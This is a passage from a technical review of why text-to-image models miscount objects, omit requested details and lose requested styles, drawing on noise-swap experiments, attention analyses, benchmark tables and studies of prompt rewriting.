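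Extra training on large numbers helped little. Yue and Vance fine-tuned the model on 1,653 of its own pictures, captioned with the true number of objects, from 12 to 30. The model learned counts up to about twelve, but when people counted the objects in its pictures, it scored only .43 for putting requests of 12 to 30 in the right order. A version trained with the counts shuffled among the captions typically drew 33 to 36 objects, whether the prompt asked for twelve or twenty-five. The model can therefore draw large groups, but it lacks a reliable connection between a large number word and the size of the group. These results come from one training recipe, so a better one might still create that connection.

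### The layout and the fine detail of the noise

Something other than the number word must then decide how many objects appear. To find it, Yue and Vance compared several changes to the prompt or the noise. They measured how far each change moved the count by averaging |Δ log(1 + *n*)|, where *n* is the number of objects. A value of .5 corresponds to a change of about 65%. They also measured how much of the composition stayed the same by shrinking both pictures to 24 × 24 grey pixels and correlating them.

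The most informative change is the fine-noise redraw. A Fourier transform splits the starting noise into patterns of different sizes, much as it splits a sound into low and high tones. Yue and Vance kept the broad patterns, those with up to eight cycles across the picture, and replaced all the finer ones with the corresponding patterns from another seed:

new noise = broad part of the first seed's noise + fine part of the second seed's noise

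The result is still ordinary random noise. The replaced part accounts for 98% of the variance, but the remaining 2% contains everything coarser than about an eighth of the image. The table gives results for SD 3.5 Medium, using SAM 3 to count objects of 64 types.

| Change | Composition kept, large requests | Movement of the count, requests of 2, 4 and 8 | Movement of the count, requests of 12, 20 and 30 |
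|---|---|---|---|
| A new number | .70 | .63 | .51 |
| A new seed | .10 | .29 | .49 |
| The number in digits | .76 | .25 | .48 |
| Fine-noise redraw | .74 | .20 | .33 |

When the requested number is small, changing it shifts the count about three times as far as redrawing the fine detail of the noise does, and shifts it towards the request. When the requested number is large, changing it shifts the count no further than a new seed would, and in no consistent direction. For these large requests, redrawing the fine detail shifts the count about two-thirds as far as changing the number does, and preserves the composition about as well. In a picture of many keys, the heap would stay in the same place, but the fine detail of the noise could determine whether it contains 14 keys or 19.

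People's counts for sixteen types gave a similar ratio of .69, with a wide interval of .38 to 1.20. Counting errors are unlikely to explain the movement, which was two and a half times as large as the difference between two separate counts of the same picture. In FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image, the number's advantage over the fine noise also shrinks as the request grows, although both models stay responsive up to larger requests.

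Zhao and colleagues found that in their fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, the noise largely set the count as well as the layout. They combined each of 100 noise arrays with 3,000 prompts, and for a given noise array the animals appeared in nearly the same places. Yue and Vance also found that the noise largely fixes the layout, but in their study the count could change a great deal while the layout stayed the same.

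The fine-tuning probably accounts for much of the difference. Zhao and colleagues trained their model on line drawings against a plain grey background, where little varies except the kind of animal and the number and positions of the copies. They suggest that this training strengthens the dependence on noise. When Yue and Vance tested FLUX.1-dev without fine-tuning, changing the requested number from twelve to twenty-five moved the count 1.64 times as far as changing the seed did, though in no reliable direction. The noise alone therefore did not determine the count in that version of the model. The findings also conflict less than they seem to, because Zhao and colleagues describe only a tendency. For the noise arrays they illustrate, about half of the images cluster around the favoured number.

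### Keeping the objects separate

Even if the network started with the right number of objects, some could merge. In a simple probability model by Wadhwa and colleagues, a picture has room for *M* distinguishable regions, and the generator places *n* objects in them at random. Two objects in the same region merge into one visible object.

One placement misses a given region with probability 1 − 1/*M*, so the region stays empty after all *n* placements with probability (1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ. The expected number of occupied regions, which is the number of visible objects, is therefore

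*M* · [1 − (1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ] = *n* − *n*(*n* − 1)/(2*M*) + smaller terms

The expected shortfall is about *n*(*n* − 1)/(2*M*), because *n* objects form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and each pair shares a region with probability 1/*M*. Doubling the number of objects therefore roughly quadruples the shortfall. With *M* = 100, the exact formula gives 0.4 missing objects for a request of ten and 1.8 for twenty. The chance that no objects merge falls from 81% for seven objects to 63% for ten and 13% for twenty.

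A generator that avoids occupied regions will lose fewer objects. If it places each object in a free region with probability λ and at random otherwise, the shortfall shrinks to about (1 − λ) times the original. With λ = 0.5, a request for twenty would lose about 0.9 objects instead of 1.8. With λ = 1, no objects would merge. This could explain why prompts for a grid scored higher in NumBench than prompts for a scene or random placement. But grid pictures may also have larger objects or simpler backgrounds, which detectors handle better, so Wadhwa and colleagues say only that the result is consistent with the model.

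Merging can only remove objects, so the collision model can't explain why generators draw too many. This is a serious gap, because all twelve systems in the GeckoNum study tended to draw too many. The model also can't explain the wrong kind of object or a learned preference for certain group sizes. It doesn't fit the drop in GPT-4o's success rate from 65% at nine objects to 12.5% at ten, either. In the model, going from nine objects to ten multiplies the success rate by 1 − 9/*M*, so this drop would require *M* to be about 11. But with 11 regions, the success rate at nine would already be below 1%.

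The collision model also predicts that the visible count keeps rising as the requested number rises, but FLUX.1-dev's count falls. If merging were the main problem, smaller objects should help by leaving more usable regions. Yue and Vance tested this in SD 3.5 Medium by adding "seen from far away" to the prompt. The objects shrank to about half their area and the median count rose to 9 or 10, but the median was about the same for requests of 12, 20 and 30. The exact-match rate did not improve (2.2%, compared with 2.5% without the phrase). This model's failure to follow large numbers was therefore not due to lack of room. Merging surely happens in some pictures, such as those where two keys share a shaft, but it is at most one of several causes.

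### Supplying the number as a layout

If a model can draw a large group but can't get the right number from the word, a program can work out the positions and give them to the model. Yue and Vance tested this with a planted grid. They cut an object out of one of the model's own pictures and pasted the requested number of copies into a grid. They then mixed this picture *y* with the starting noise:

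start = (1 − σ) · *E*(*y*) + σ · noise

Here *E* is the encoder that compresses the picture, and σ was 0.909, so the grid had a weight of only about 9%. SD 3.5 Medium then ran the last 31 of its usual 40 steps with an ordinary prompt. People found exactly the requested number in 59% of the resulting images, compared with 4% when the model used the prompt alone.

The 59% may somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because it comes from requests for 12, 16, 20, 25 and 30 objects, all of which fill every row of the grid. In another set of objects, counted by SAM 3, the method was exact in 63% of images for twelve objects but only 34% for thirteen and 30% for seventeen. The improvement over the plain prompt is still large. Describing the grid in words, such as "twelve cribs arranged in three rows of four", helped much less. No wording that Yue and Vance tried was exact in more than 7% of images.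 A grid of plain ellipses in the object's average colour reached 24%, and a grid of the object itself reached 52%, again according to SAM 3.

Yue and Vance also tested prompts that conflicted with the grid. When the prompt asked for a different number of objects than the grid contained, three models drew the prompt's number in at most 3.5% of images. After a correction for chance matches, they kept the grid's number in 50–64%. When the prompt named a different object of similar shape, SD 3.5 Medium turned most of the grid into that object in 75% of images. The prompt could therefore still change the kind of object but hardly the number. The test is somewhat biased against the number word, because the grid is introduced just as the steps in which number words act are ending.

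Zhao and colleagues supply the layout through the starting noise, using a program that chooses a box for each requested object and alters the noise inside it. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on this altered noise and tested it on rabbits, which were not in the training drawings. The table gives exact-match rates in per cent.

| Starting noise | 1–10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | Above 30 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
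| Ordinary | 77.8 | 19.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 20.0 |
| A smooth bump added in each box | 86.7 | 62.0 | 30.0 | 12.4 | 39.2 |
| The same noise sample in every box | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.6 | 63.8 | 81.0 |
| Weaker noise in each box | 87.8 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 75.0 | 85.3 |

The two methods with the best counts also made the objects look less natural. The smooth bump caused no noticeable loss of quality but improved accuracy much less. Describing each animal separately in the prompt, without changing the noise, raised the overall rate to only 25.8%. In more realistic scenes with two to six objects, the best method raised the rate from 74.8% to 86.3%.

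Other remedies use specialised models that accept boxes as an extra input. When the same kind of grid was supplied as boxes, GLIGEN drew the exact number in 46% of images and InstanceAssemble in 68%. GLIGEN sometimes filled a box with something that didn't look like the requested object, so its images can have the right count and still not match the prompt.

CountGen, which ranked first on NumBench for prompts with one kind of object, also belongs to this family. Yue and Vance group it with methods that correct the layout. Bounded Attention did better than CountGen on prompts with two kinds of object, so it may be more relevant to images of keys and a map on a table.

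In these remedies, an ordinary program does the counting, so they don't rely on the weak connection between the word and the count. They should help most above ten, where the word has the least effect. For seven keys, the gain would probably be smaller, since the word already pushes the count in the right direction. But the layout can make a heap of keys look like a catalogue page, and the planted grids lowered the pictures' scores on an automatic measure of visual appeal. About two in five pictures from planted grids still had the wrong count, so someone would have to check the result anyway.

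Some models may use a similar solution on their own. When asked for 12 to 30 objects, Qwen-Image arranged them in complete rows and columns in about a third of its pictures, although the prompt did not specify a grid. The count was exact in 37% of these pictures and in 13% of the others. The regular arrangement may help the model produce the right number, or the objects that suit a grid may also be easier to draw.

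### How far this applies to closed systems

Yue and Vance tested no closed systems, and neither did Jeong and colleagues in their training experiments. Closed systems show similar failures, but the causes may differ. Even the open models differ from one another. A conclusion drawn from SD 3.5 Medium alone would have been wrong for Qwen-Image at requests for 12 to 25 objects.

Problems that come from learning to imitate captioned pictures are the most likely to carry over to token-based systems. The findings about noise are less certain to apply, because these systems have no starting noise to redraw, although their random draws could play a similar part. Switching to a token-based design doesn't seem to be enough to fix counting, and Zhao and colleagues cite GPT-4o's errors as evidence.

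Closed products may also contain stages that the experiments on open models leave out. For example, a language model that rewrites the prompt could plan an arrangement before the generator starts. Describing a grid in words didn't help SD 3.5 Medium, but a newer generator may follow such a description better.

Most of the layout remedies require more than a text prompt, such as the ability to alter the starting noise or supply boxes. But the same-noise test doesn't require access to the network's internals, so outsiders could run it on a closed diffusion model if the company let them fix the seed and turn off prompt rewriting.

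## Why requested objects and details go missing

An image generator has no step that counts the requested objects or makes sure each one appears. Each region of the picture draws on the words of the prompt separately, so a word can end up with little influence anywhere. With short prompts, the best systems now rarely leave out a whole object. They more often put it in the wrong place or give it another object's colour, and sometimes they draw the ordinary version of an unusual request. A picture fails if it gets any one detail wrong, so even a small error rate per detail makes long prompts unreliable.

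### Four outcomes

| Outcome | Request | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| An object is absent | a yellow bowl and a blue cat | a bowl and no cat |
| Two objects merge | a cat and a dog | one animal with a cat's body and a dog's face |
| An attribute moves to the wrong object | a red bench and a yellow clock | a red clock |
| The usual version replaces the unusual one | a person in a pool whose water has infinitely strong surface tension | the person stands in the water instead of on it |

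The pool example comes from *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* by Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026). The other examples come from *Attend-and-Excite* by Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), a study of Stable Diffusion and some methods for improving it. One of those methods, Composable Diffusion, produced the merged animal.

These errors violate different requirements in the prompt. If the map is missing, the image also fails the requirements that the map be folded and on the table. If the bench and the clock swap colours, a check that looks for each word separately would still pass the image, because both objects and both colours are present.

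### How the words reach the picture

Inside the denoising network, each region of the picture has its own vector, and each token of the prompt has a vector from the text encoder. A cross-attention layer combines them in four steps:

1. The network multiplies the vector of region *i* by a learned matrix to get a query *q*ᵢ. It multiplies the vector of token *n* by two other matrices to get a key *k*ₙ and a value *v*ₙ.
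2. It scores the match between region and token as *q*ᵢ · *k*ₙ / √*d*, where *d* is the length of the query.
3. It turns the region's scores into positive shares that add up to 1: *A*ᵢₙ = exp(scoreᵢₙ) / Σₘ exp(scoreᵢₘ).
4. It adds up the values in proportion to these shares, Σₙ *A*ᵢₙ *v*ₙ, and uses the result to update the region's vector.

If a region gives "keys" a share of 0.7 and "map" a share of 0.1, the region takes in mostly what the network associates with keys.

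The shares for each region add up to 1 across the words, but a word's shares don't have to reach any particular total across the regions. "Map" can therefore get a smaller share than "keys" or "table" in every region without disrupting the calculation. Nothing ties "brass" to the regions that show the keys, so the table can draw on that word too. The text encoder helps somewhat, because it mixes information between neighbouring words before the picture begins. In "a blue cat", for example, the vector for "cat" contains some information about "blue".

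### A word without a region

Chefer and colleagues proposed that an object goes missing when no region attends strongly to its word. They tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.4 by intervening while the model generated the picture. At a given step, their program averages the attention maps at a resolution of 16 × 16, which gives each word a grid of 256 shares. It discards the share of a marker for the start of the text, which is always large, and rescales the rest. It then blurs each grid slightly. If *A*ˢ is the grid for subject word *s*, the loss is

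*L* = maxₛ [1 − max(*A*ˢ)]

The inner maximum is the word's peak, its largest share in any region. The outer maximum picks out the word with the lowest peak. If "keys" peaks at 0.7 and "map" at 0.2, the loss is 0.8 and comes entirely from "map". The program then works out how the loss depends on each value in the noisy array *z* and shifts the array in the direction that lowers it:

*z*′ = *z* − α∇*L*

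Here α sets the size of the shift. The network's weights stay the same, and ordinary denoising continues from *z*′. At the next step, a different word may have the lowest peak.

The program makes these shifts only in the first 25 of 50 steps, because later shifts hardly move the objects and leave visible flaws. At three of these steps, it can repeat the shift up to 20 times until every subject word reaches a minimum peak. This minimum is 0.05 at the first of them, 0.5 at the second and 0.8 at the third. The shifts and repeats raised the time per picture from about 6 seconds to between 10 and 15.

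For the main test, Chefer and colleagues wrote 276 prompts with two subjects each and generated 64 pictures per prompt. A captioning model described the pictures, and CLIP measured how similar the captions were to the prompts. For pairs of animals, the similarity rose from 0.767 to 0.806, and the other prompts improved by about as much. In a smaller test, 65 people compared sets of pictures from four methods and chose the set that best matched each prompt. They preferred Attend-and-Excite in 91% of responses for pairs of animals and about 77% for the rest. Neither test measured the share of pictures in which an object was missing.

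Raising the weakest peak changed the pictures, which is good evidence that attention matters. But a high peak doesn't guarantee a complete object. When the program skipped the blurring, "crown" could reach a very high share on a small patch of a rabbit's head without a full crown appearing. Multiplying a word's existing shares, as the editing method Prompt-to-Prompt does, wasn't enough either, because an absent object has no place in the picture for the method to strengthen.

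The account also doesn't explain why a word had a low peak to begin with. Later methods intervene at other points. InitNO adjusts the starting noise to reduce conflicts between subjects, and ToMe merges tokens that belong together, which should keep an attribute with its object (both described in *ODC*, Kamali, Azam and colleagues, 2026). Kamali and colleagues correct the text vectors after comparing a first picture with the prompt. This raised CLIP scores by up to 5.4%, but their method already uses the same general kind of similarity measure to guide generation, so the gain is weak evidence that more objects appear. These varied repairs suggest that neglect has several causes, or that a change at one stage can compensate for a fault at another.

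### What newer models changed

Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX.1 models no longer have separate cross-attention layers. They put the text tokens and the image regions in one sequence in which every element attends to every other, so the text vectors can change as the picture develops. But each region's shares still add up to 1, and a word can still have a low share in every region. Many newer models also have larger text encoders. According to Kamali and colleagues, the developers of Google's Imagen found that enlarging the text encoder improved the match with the prompt far more than enlarging the diffusion model.

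The human study for GenEval 2 shows how much has improved. Kamath and colleagues built prompts by randomly combining 40 objects, 18 attributes, nine relations and the numbers from two to seven, such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". For half of the 800 prompts, one person per picture marked whether each atom was present. The table gives the percentage of atoms that each of the eight models satisfied.

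| Model | Object | Attribute | Verb | Position | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 55.1 | 30.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| SDXL | 74.1 | 42.4 | 28.9 | 16.0 | 28.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 87.0 | 65.5 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 49.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 91.6 | 70.3 | 55.6 | 39.5 | 52.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 88.4 | 68.3 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 55.6 |
| Bagel | 92.9 | 75.9 | 57.8 | 50.6 | 55.6 |
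| Qwen-Image | 99.1 | 85.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0 | 91.4 | 86.7 | 70.2 | 70.1 |

Stable Diffusion 2.1 lost nearly half of the requested objects, while Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image lost about one in a hundred. The models also differ in size and training data, so the table can't show how much of this difference is due to the encoders or the new form of attention. Many of the remaining attribute errors are colours or materials on the wrong object. The figures for verbs such as "chasing" are the least certain, because they appear to rest on only 45 cases per model.

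Even so, no model got most of the prompts entirely right. The best result was 35.8%, from Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts.

### Losses before the picture begins

Some requirements never reach the denoising network. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens. The fifteen words about the keys fit within that limit, but a rewriter can easily exceed it. Kamath and colleagues let GPT-4o use almost 110 words. If a rewrite that long started with the metal and the light and mentioned the map only at the end, a model whose only text encoder is CLIP would receive no information about the map.

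A longer limit solves only part of the problem. *DetailMaster* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 4,116 prompts averaging 285 tokens, and CLIP can take only about the first quarter of a prompt that long. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has only CLIP, got 21% of the objects' attributes and 6% of the relations right. FLUX.1-dev also has a T5 encoder, which can take up to 512 tokens. It got 51% and 47% right, so about half of these details were still missing or wrong even though most of the prompts should have fitted. It did much better on properties of the whole scene, with 96% for the background and 97% for the lighting. Vision-language models did the scoring and may have made some mistakes.

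Part of the reason is that training captions are often short. Two widely used collections average only about 10 and 20 tokens per caption. In an experiment with a modified SDXL, Jiao and colleagues found that the improvement depended on both a higher limit and training with long, detailed prompts. Accuracy also fell steadily as the prompts grew longer. Conversely, *i1* (2026) reports that models trained only on long captions do poorly on short prompts, which is one reason for developers to add a rewriter.

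In the GenEval 2 study, rewriting the prompt helped every model tested with it. The share of prompts that FLUX.1-dev got fully correct rose from 15.3% to 29.5%. Qwen-Image improved from 26.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image gained only 1.3 points. But a model can improve on average and still do worse on some prompts. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) warns that many rewriters invent details that stray from the request, and recommends leaving a clear prompt almost unchanged. *Lens* (2026) instructs its rewriter to keep every explicit object, count and attribute, even those that are unusual or hard to draw.

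Prompt rewriting can have a low reported error rate and still drop requirements, because some omissions may not count as errors. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025) counts removing an object or attribute as an error, but not leaving out a number, as long as the new text doesn't imply a different quantity. Changing "seven brass keys" to "brass keys" would therefore not count as an error, even though the prompt given to the generator would no longer specify seven.

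A language model can also change a request by "correcting" it. *Maestro* (2025) describes a system that revises the prompt over several rounds, and reports that the language model may treat a fantastical scene as illogical and replace it with a more sensible one. Later rounds can take the prompt further from the original, so the system checks each revision against the user's request.

### When the usual version wins

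The generator can make the same kind of substitution with an accurate prompt. To measure this, Lei and colleagues wrote 1,092 scenarios in three versions. The factual version follows the ordinary laws of nature or society. The explicit version changes a law and describes what the picture should show as a result. The implicit version changes the law and leaves the generator to work out the result. The explicit version is the clearest test of reversion, because the prompt itself states the unusual outcome. Two vision-language models scored pictures from 14 generators between 0 and 1. These are some of the scores from one of them, Qwen3-VL:

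| Generator | Factual | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | .95 | .67 | .59 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | .92 | .66 | .50 |
| FLUX.2-dev | .81 | .42 | .26 |
| Qwen-Image | .83 | .35 | .24 |
| BAGEL | .80 | .29 | .16 |

All 14 generators scored lower on the explicit version than on the factual one, but the scoring exaggerates the drop. If a generator scored below 0.5 on the factual version of a scenario, Lei and colleagues set its other two scores to zero. They also told the first judge, Qwen3-VL, to be "objective and balanced" with factual pictures and to look for flaws in the others. The second judge, Gemini-3-Pro, had milder instructions and gave Nano Banana Pro .93 for the factual version and .76 for the explicit one, a much smaller drop than with Qwen3-VL. Still, most open models lost more than half of their factual score with either judge.

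Further tests on the ten open models help show how much of this comes from their tendency to draw what is usual. In one, the models drew pairs of things that often or rarely appear together. They scored .92 to .99 on the common pairs and .80 to .90 on the rare ones, where the errors included missing and merged objects. In another, Lei and colleagues replaced the names of the unusual objects or attributes with descriptions, which should help if the names prompt the usual appearance. Every model's score rose, but only by .09 for FLUX.2-dev and less for the others, and some of the gain may have come from the more detailed wording.

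The third test used simple symbols and a rule, such as the direction of gravity. FLUX.2-dev scored .53 with the normal rules and .52 with altered ones, and Qwen-Image scored .40 with both. These models had about as much trouble following normal rules as altered ones, so not every failure in the main test happens because a model reverts to what is usual.

A good rewrite of the prompt can also help here. GenOlympiad includes prompts that contradict common knowledge, such as one in which a football team celebrates because it has the lowest score. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-Image-2.5 met every hard requirement in 23.0% of these tasks with the original prompts and in 33.0% with rewrites by GPT-5.6 Sol. Rewrites by PromptEnhancer-32B lowered the figure slightly, to 21.3%.

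### Why long specifications fail

Suppose that a prompt has *N* atoms, that atom *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, and that the atoms succeed or fail independently. Then the probability that the whole picture is right is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If a prompt asks for eight objects or details and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all eight will be right in 0.95⁸ = 66% of pictures. At 90% each, that falls to 43%. For all eight to be right in 90% of pictures, the model would have to get each one right 98.7% of the time.

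Atoms are not independent, but the share of fully correct pictures can vary only within a limited range. With eight atoms, each right 95% of the time, a picture has 0.4 misses on average. That share would be 60% if no picture had more than one miss, and 95% if all the misses fell in the same pictures. Assuming independence gives about 66%, near the lower end. Some misses do occur together, since a picture that leaves out a map also leaves out its folds.

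The GenEval 2 data allow a test. The table compares the percentage of fully correct pictures with the prediction *p*ᴺ, where *p* is the model's overall success rate per atom. Without rewriting, *p* is 84.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 67.0% for FLUX.1-dev.

| Atoms | Gemini, observed | Gemini, predicted | FLUX.1-dev, observed | FLUX.1-dev, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58 | 60 | 48 | 30 |
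| 4 | 58 | 51 | 28 | 20 |
| 5 | 42 | 43 | 16 | 14 |
| 6 | 36 | 36 | 26 | 9 |
| 7 | 18 | 31 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 20 | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 12 | 22 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 18 | 0 | 2 |

Each observed figure comes from about 50 pictures, so single rows are uncertain. For three to six atoms combined, 97 of Gemini's 200 pictures were correct, close to the predicted 95. For seven to ten atoms, only 27 were correct, compared with a predicted 48. Qwen-Image shows the same pattern, with 18 correct pictures for the longer prompts, compared with a predicted 38.

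The most likely explanation for the shortfall is that each atom becomes less reliable as the prompt grows. This agrees with the results of Jiao and colleagues, and with the earlier finding that a second kind of object makes both counts harder to get right. It would also explain why FLUX.1-dev did better than predicted on short prompts, since its overall rate includes the long ones. Long prompts may also contain more of the difficult atoms, but that isn't enough to explain Gemini's results. The hardest combination of ten atoms in the benchmark has three objects, three counts, two attributes and two positions. Multiplying Gemini's success rates for these kinds of atom gives 14%, well above the observed 4%. Misses that fall in the same picture can't explain the shortfall either, because they would raise the share of correct pictures.

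Gemini's rates for each kind of atom give an estimated 36% chance of getting the keys, the map and the table right, ignoring the linocut style. That is probably too high, because only 20% of its eight-atom pictures were fully correct and seven is the largest number in the benchmark. The estimate is more useful for comparing the effects of different errors. It would rise only to 38% if the model never lost an object, but to 52% if it always got the count right.

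## How the requested style is lost, and how to measure it

The estimates for the keys and the map don't cover the linocut style, which fails differently from an object or a count. Style belongs to the whole picture, so no detector can put a box around it, and a picture can have the requested style only partly. Some style words have almost no effect on the picture, some prompt rewrites add features of another medium, and some training methods produce a look that nobody requested. Current measures can probably distinguish a linocut from a photograph, but they may not be able to distinguish it from a woodcut, which looks much more similar.

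### The parts of a style

*DiffSim* (2024), a paper on measuring visual similarity, describes artistic style as a set of global characteristics such as colour, brushwork, composition and perspective. Splitting the style into parts that a viewer can look for helps when checking a picture against a prompt.

| Part | What it covers | In a linocut |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | the material and process | ink pressed onto paper from a cut sheet |
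| Technique | how the maker works the material | gouge marks in the cleared areas |
| Palette | the number and range of colours | usually a few flat inks |
| Line | the width and character of edges | hard edges, little fine detail |
| Period | a date or movement | open |
| Named manner | an artist or school | open |

The words "linocut print" specify the medium and most of the technique and line. They don't specify the period or the maker's manner, so a print that looks as if it was made in 1930 is as correct as one that looks as if it was made last year. The palette depends on the rest of the prompt. Many linocuts are black on white, but a black-and-white print wouldn't satisfy the request for a green table.

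A picture can also match only part of the requested style, with flat colours and hard edges but no gouge marks. Whoever checks the picture should therefore decide beforehand which features it must have.

### A broken request and a changed default

When a prompt names no style, the model still produces a picture with one. A change in that default style doesn't violate the prompt, even if a regular user notices and dislikes the change.

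Such changes can occur when a company replaces a slow generator with a faster version that needs, say, four steps instead of thirty. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultShift*, compared 14 pairs of slow and fast models. They used 48 objects in four templates, such as "a close-up photo of a" followed by the object, which makes 192 prompts. Each model produced 64 pictures per prompt, and a vision-language model assigned each picture one of eleven colours or the label "unclear". For each prompt, they then compared the two models' shares of each colour *k*:

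shift = ½ Σₖ |*P*fast(*k*) − *P*slow(*k*)| − η

The term η corrects for chance. It is the average difference between two random samples of the slow model's own results. Suppose the slow model draws 40% white mugs, 40% blue and 20% red, and the fast one draws 20% white, 40% blue and 40% red. Before the correction, the shift is 0.2, because a fifth of the fast model's mugs would have to change colour to match the slow model's mix.

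The average shift ranged from 0.054 for a fast version of SDXL called LCM to 0.303 for another called NitroFusion. SDXL Turbo, at 0.254, produced less grey and more warm colours than SDXL, while the fast version of FLUX.1-dev moved in the opposite direction. People's labels for 1,000 pictures from six of the pairs gave nearly the same ranking. Backgrounds and lighting changed less than colours, and the viewpoint hardly changed.

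None of these pictures was wrong, because the prompts didn't specify a colour. When Yin and colleagues named the colour in the prompt, the shift fell by 74% to 90% in the five pairs they tested. The remaining shift may include objects in the wrong colour as well as labelling mistakes. Naming a property therefore prevents most of the change in it, and naming a style may have a similar effect. But the main templates all asked for photographs, so the result doesn't show whether a requested style such as linocut would be kept.

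Ordinary quality scores would not have revealed the shift. Changes in CLIP similarity, an aesthetic score and a score that predicts people's preferences each explained less than 5% of the differences in colour shift between objects.

### Style words with little effect

A style word can reach the generator unchanged and still have almost no effect on the picture. For *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025), Su, Shechtman and colleagues built a collection of 1.95 million pictures to test whether a program can tell which artist a prompt named. They considered including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev, but found that an artist's name often had little or no effect on these models' pictures, even in a short prompt. Most of the researchers' examples are photorealistic and nearly identical in style to pictures generated without the name.

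These are examples, so they don't give a failure rate. Su and colleagues suggest that the developers may have filtered the training data, and that the models might still reproduce a style if the prompt described it. A user who wants a particular artist's style could therefore try describing its palette, line and technique.

For the older models that did respond to names, Su and colleagues generated pictures with and without the name from the same seed and compared them using CLIP. The table gives the average similarity, where a lower value means the name changed the picture more.

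| Model | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | .520 | .643 |
| SDXL | .571 | .738 |
| PixArt-Σ | .632 | .816 |

The artist's name changed the picture less when the prompt was long. Content may explain part of this, since a detailed prompt fixes more of the content and CLIP measures content as well as style. But a classifier that used features designed for style also did worse on long prompts. It detected whether the prompt had named an artist with 70.2% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for short prompts and 50% for guessing.

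Another likely reason is that style words conflict. The long prompts came from real users, and many contain several style words. One asks for both the style of Alphonse Mucha, known for his Art Nouveau posters, and a "realistic 3d render". Each added artist's name also changes the picture less than the one before. With short prompts in SDXL, the similarity was .571 between pictures with no name and one name, .711 between one and two names, and .782 between two and three.

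Linocut is a technique, not a person, so developers have less reason to remove it from the training data. The greater risk is that the model never learned a technique because it is obscure. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied the images that Midjourney, a popular commercial generator, produces for unknown terms. For example, the Tagalog word "pagpag", for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, can produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. They call such results *default images*, meaning pictures with much the same subject and style that appear for many unrelated prompts.

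Simonen and colleagues looked for default images in ordinary use by analysing more than 750,000 Midjourney pictures. They grouped the pictures by visual similarity and kept the groups whose prompts had little in common. They think these images come from regions of the model's internal space that no strong concept occupies, but this is hard to test in a closed product.

Most Midjourney users probably see few default images, according to Simonen and colleagues, because familiar words dominate unfamiliar ones. The same effect may cause an unfamiliar style to be lost. If someone asks for seven brass keys as a mokulito print (a form of lithography on wood), the picture may well show keys but may not look like a mokulito print.

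### Rewriting that adds another medium

A rewriter can drop the word "linocut", or keep it and add details that contradict it. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* shows how such details can get into a prompt. Its system generates pictures from several rewrites and scores them with an automatic judge. A language model then compares the high- and low-scoring prompts, infers what probably raises the score, and writes new versions based on that.

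In one example, the user asks for a photo of a vintage camera between two teacups in a greenhouse. The language model added details such as the lighting, the degree of background blur or the kinds of plants, depending on the judge. Background blur suits a photograph, but in a linocut it would contradict the medium. The system only permits rewrites that preserve the meaning of the original prompt, and the judge compares the pictures with that prompt. But a judge that gives little weight to style could still favour a version that weakens the linocut style.

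Published figures on how often commercial rewriters drop or contradict a style are hard to find. Someone who can see the rewritten prompt can at least look for words that don't fit a print, such as "bokeh", "cinematic" or "photorealistic".

### Training that instils a look

Training on rewritten prompts can also change the model itself. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies methods in which a generator learns from its own mistakes. A vision-language model, the critic, examines a picture. If the prompt asked for four brown monkeys and the picture shows three, the critic writes a longer prompt that stresses the number four. A copy of the generator then works from the longer prompt, and training pushes the original to give the same result from the user's short prompt.

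But the critic changes more than the number. In one example, it put the monkeys on a mossy log in golden sunset light. In 59% to 74% of its revisions, the usual critic added a setting or lighting that nobody had requested. The generator learns these additions along with the correction.

Li and colleagues propose a method that subtracts the additions. It uses the critic's revised prompt *r* and a twin, *r*′, with the same wording except that it describes the mistake ("three monkeys"). If *c* is the user's prompt and *v* is the direction of travel that a flow model predicts, the training target is

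*v*(*c*) + λ*w* · [*v*(*r*) − *v*(*r*′)]

Both revised prompts mention the log and the sunset, so the subtraction largely cancels them out and leaves the difference between three and four. The factor λ sets the strength of the correction, and *w* gives more weight to the noisy early steps, when the layout forms.

To make the side effect easy to measure, they told the critic to include sunset light in every revision. They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with different amounts of the critic's additions put back into the target. The table gives the automatic GenEval 2 score and the share of pictures with a sunset.

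| Weight of the critic's additions | GenEval 2 score | Sunsets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 19.6 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 30.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 28.2 | 95.4 |
| 1 | 23.6 | 99.5 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 99.6 |

At a weight of 0.5, nearly every picture had a sunset, yet the model scored far better than before training because the benchmark doesn't penalise unrequested lighting.

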